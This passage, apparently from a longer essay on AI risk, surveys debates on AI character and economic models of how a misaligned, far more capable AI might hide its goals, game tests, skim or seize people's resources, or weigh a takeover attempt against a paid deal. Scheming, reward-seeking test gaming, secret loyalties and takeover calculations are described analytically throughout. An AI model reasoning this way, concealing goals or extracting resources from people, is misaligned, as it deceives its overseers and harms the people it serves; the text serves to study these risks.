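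It could also replace schemers with models that have a different fault. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that a model that wants only reward doesn't need to reason about how reward serves another goal. Such a model may therefore be cheaper to run than a schemer, but it still has a reason to game any test it can.

Waiting has a downside for the schemer too, because in the meantime it does useful work for its developer, which may include research that helps people detect schemers.

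### The debate over AI character

If customers rarely see how a model behaves in unusual situations, its developer may have a lot of freedom to decide what it does in them. Researchers disagree about how much developers' choices matter.

Barnett (2024), in *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, argues that consumer preferences and regulation will shape AI systems more than developers' own values will. He expects AI to improve gradually, with no single moment when one team builds the first general AI and decides its values, so these pressures should continue. He concludes that people who want to influence AI should worry less about particular executives' virtues and more about market structure and institutions.

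Barnett accepts that some facts point the other way. AI has large economies of scale, which may leave only a few firms and make the leaders hard to displace. A government might take over development entirely, or developers might become rich enough to have unusual political power.

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) take the opposite side, but first set out the case against their view. By character, they mean the stable dispositions that shape what an AI system does in ethically significant situations, such as how honest or obedient it is. The opposing argument is that competition for customers, public approval and military power may push all developers towards similar characters, perhaps very helpful ones that flatter their users, or towards letting each user choose the AI's character.

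Instructions further limit how much a model's character affects what it does. When the user can check the answer to a task, the model can do little except supply it or refuse. If the model resists, the user can ignore its objections, split the task into parts that look innocent, or retrain the model. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of an AI company deciding how to divide its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. An AI adviser might influence the decision slightly, but people would make it, and market forces and the leaders' priorities would matter far more.

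MacAskill and Davidson think these constraints are real but leave a good deal of room, for four reasons.

Competition may constrain AI developers only loosely. Companies with very different cultures succeed in the same market, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already behave differently. There may be only a few leading developers, or just one at a critical moment. If AI progress is very fast, competition may not have time to eliminate choices that reduce profits only slightly. Users' instructions also give AI systems some freedom, because people often don't know exactly what they want. Someone who asks a chatbot how to choose a candidate may be content with many kinds of answer.

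Some changes to a model could benefit society a lot while barely hurting the developer. For example, users may find it mildly annoying when a model encourages them to think about their values, but few would switch to another model because of it.

**Rare situations.** Constitutional crises are too rare for customers to choose a model by how it behaves in one. But if the army and police relied on the model, its behaviour in a crisis could matter enormously.

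What people demand from AI depends partly on the AI they have already used. If early models refuse to help with unethical requests, people may come to expect that and be horrified by a model that helps. If early models behave like tools, people may expect help with anything legal. Either expectation could sustain itself, particularly because today's models help build later ones.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill separates rare situations with very high stakes from common ones with medium stakes that add up. The expected cost formula shows why competition may fail to correct either. If a model loses $1,000 in one task in a million, the probability *p* is tiny, and the developer loses a tenth of a cent per task on average. The expected cost is the same if a model annoys every user just enough to lose a tenth of a cent each time, because the loss *L* is tiny.

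Barnett's evidence comes from commercial models such as GPT-4, which market forces had already visibly shaped. This is good evidence about behaviour that customers see every day, but little evidence about how a model would behave in a constitutional crisis. Regulators can check for more than customers can, because they can require tests of situations that have never occurred. But they have to think of those situations, just as someone writing a contract has to foresee each misuse.

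MacAskill and Davidson are mainly interested in using this freedom to give models better characters, but it also allows hidden goals. If a developer can make its model slightly more public-spirited without losing customers, it can also make the model slightly more loyal to its owner.

Developers may not be able to use the freedom that competition leaves them as they wish. In the comments on Forethought's essay, titled *AI character is a big deal* online, a critic objected that it assumes developers can reliably give a model particular values. One of the authors agreed that work on AI character is less valuable if alignment is very hard, because it depends on a predictable link between the character developers aim for and the one they get. If that link is weak, accidents of training will determine much of what competition leaves open. This affects which remedies could work, because penalties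 can deter a person from planting a secret loyalty but cannot deter a training process, as *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out.

### When an AI system can act openly

An AI system has to hide its goal only while people can punish it. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) considers what might restrain an AI system that is far more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. In his example, the system needs zinc, which people own, and it can buy or steal it.

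Thompson starts with a case in which people can still punish theft, but do so only if punishment costs them less than the theft. If a theft costs them 3 and punishing it costs 10, they tolerate it, so even a system that people can control may get away with small thefts.

In the next case, nobody can punish the system, but other equally strong AI systems control neighbouring areas. People can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local system can steal everything at once, after which people start to leave, or it can take a smaller amount each period so that they stay.

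Let *S* be what it gains in the period when it steals everything, *T* what it gains each period by skimming, and *r* what it can still take each period after people have left. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places today on one unit that it will receive next period. A patient system has a *δ* close to 1. It prefers skimming if

*T* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δr* / (1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to

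*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *r*).

Suppose stealing everything brings in 100 and skimming brings in 40 a period.

| What it can still take after people leave (*r*) | Patience needed (*δ*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | No amount is enough |

The more production people can take with them if they leave, the less patient the system has to be to restrain itself. But the threat of leaving only limits how much zinc the system takes, so even in the good outcome people lose some every period and get nothing for it.

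Thompson then considers a single dominant system with no rivals. It may still hold back from taking everything, because people who lose everything have less reason to produce more. The same inequality applies, but *r* now stands for what the system can take from a population that has stopped producing much. Following the economist Mancur Olson, Thompson calls this an encompassing interest, meaning that the system gains more by taxing people than by ruining them.

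In the last case, the system has only one chance to take anything, and people can respond by producing just enough to live on. To get more, the system has to pay in advance, which it will do if the zinc is worth waiting for. If the purchase would be worth 50 on delivery and leaving people alone is worth 30 now, the system will pay as long as it values a unit on delivery at 0.6 or more today. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the system, they cannot leave, and the system is short-sighted.

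Leaving may be harder than it is in the model, where people can still move after the system has stolen everything. A real system might prevent them from leaving. People also have to notice the theft before they respond to it, so the threat of leaving does little to deter a system that steals secretly. And a country whose army and power grid depended on one AI system could not replace it as quickly as a person can switch chatbots.

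Rivals help only if they take less and do not cooperate. Thompson acknowledges that people lose the option of leaving if the systems collude or one becomes much stronger than the rest. The agents that attacked Hugging Face helped one another, so AI systems will not necessarily be rivals.

Thompson also assumes that people will keep producing something worth having. He argues that even a system that could make zinc better than people can would leave zinc to them, because it would have more valuable uses for its computing. But Reed's interview with the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving raises the possibility that machines could eventually produce and consume everything themselves, leaving people with no economic importance. If people's output were worth only 5 a period, and seizing their land and energy once were worth 100 with nothing left to take later, the system would restrain itself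 only if *δ* were at least 0.95. If supporting people took more resources than they produced, the system would not restrain itself, however patient it was. Thompson suggests that people could pay an indifferent system to do less harm, but they would need to have something it wanted.

Competition can undermine the assumption that AI systems are patient. Thompson expects them to be patient because they have no natural lifespan, but a system that expects a rival or a newer model to replace it has less reason to think about the future. Suppose it values next period's zinc almost as much as today's, with a *δ* of 0.99, but has only a 70% chance of still being in control by then. Its effective *δ* is about 0.69, below the 0.75 it needs in the second row of the table, so there it would steal everything. Competition gives people alternatives, but it can also make each system more likely to take what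 it can now. This would not apply if the system cared only about its goal and expected its successor to share it.

A patient system is also better at hiding its goals. The same patience that leads a dominant system to tax people rather than rob them would lead a weaker one to perform well for years while waiting to act on its goals.

In the period between hiding and open theft, a system could try to seize control but might fail. Thompson's model leaves out this period because, in the model, theft always succeeds unless people punish it. In an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argues that the system's attitude to risk would matter a great deal during this period. He imagines a system with a 50% chance of taking over a world economy worth about a quadrillion dollars. If the system values every dollar equally, people would have to offer it $500 trillion to make a peaceful deal as attractive as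 attempting a takeover.

A risk-averse system would settle for much less. If each doubling of its wealth is worth the same to it, and a failed attempt would leave it with $1 million, it would accept about $32 billion. MacAskill therefore suggests training AI systems to be risk-averse and paying those that reveal they are misaligned. But a system with a hidden goal would accept only if it believed that people would keep their promise to pay and that the offer was not another test.
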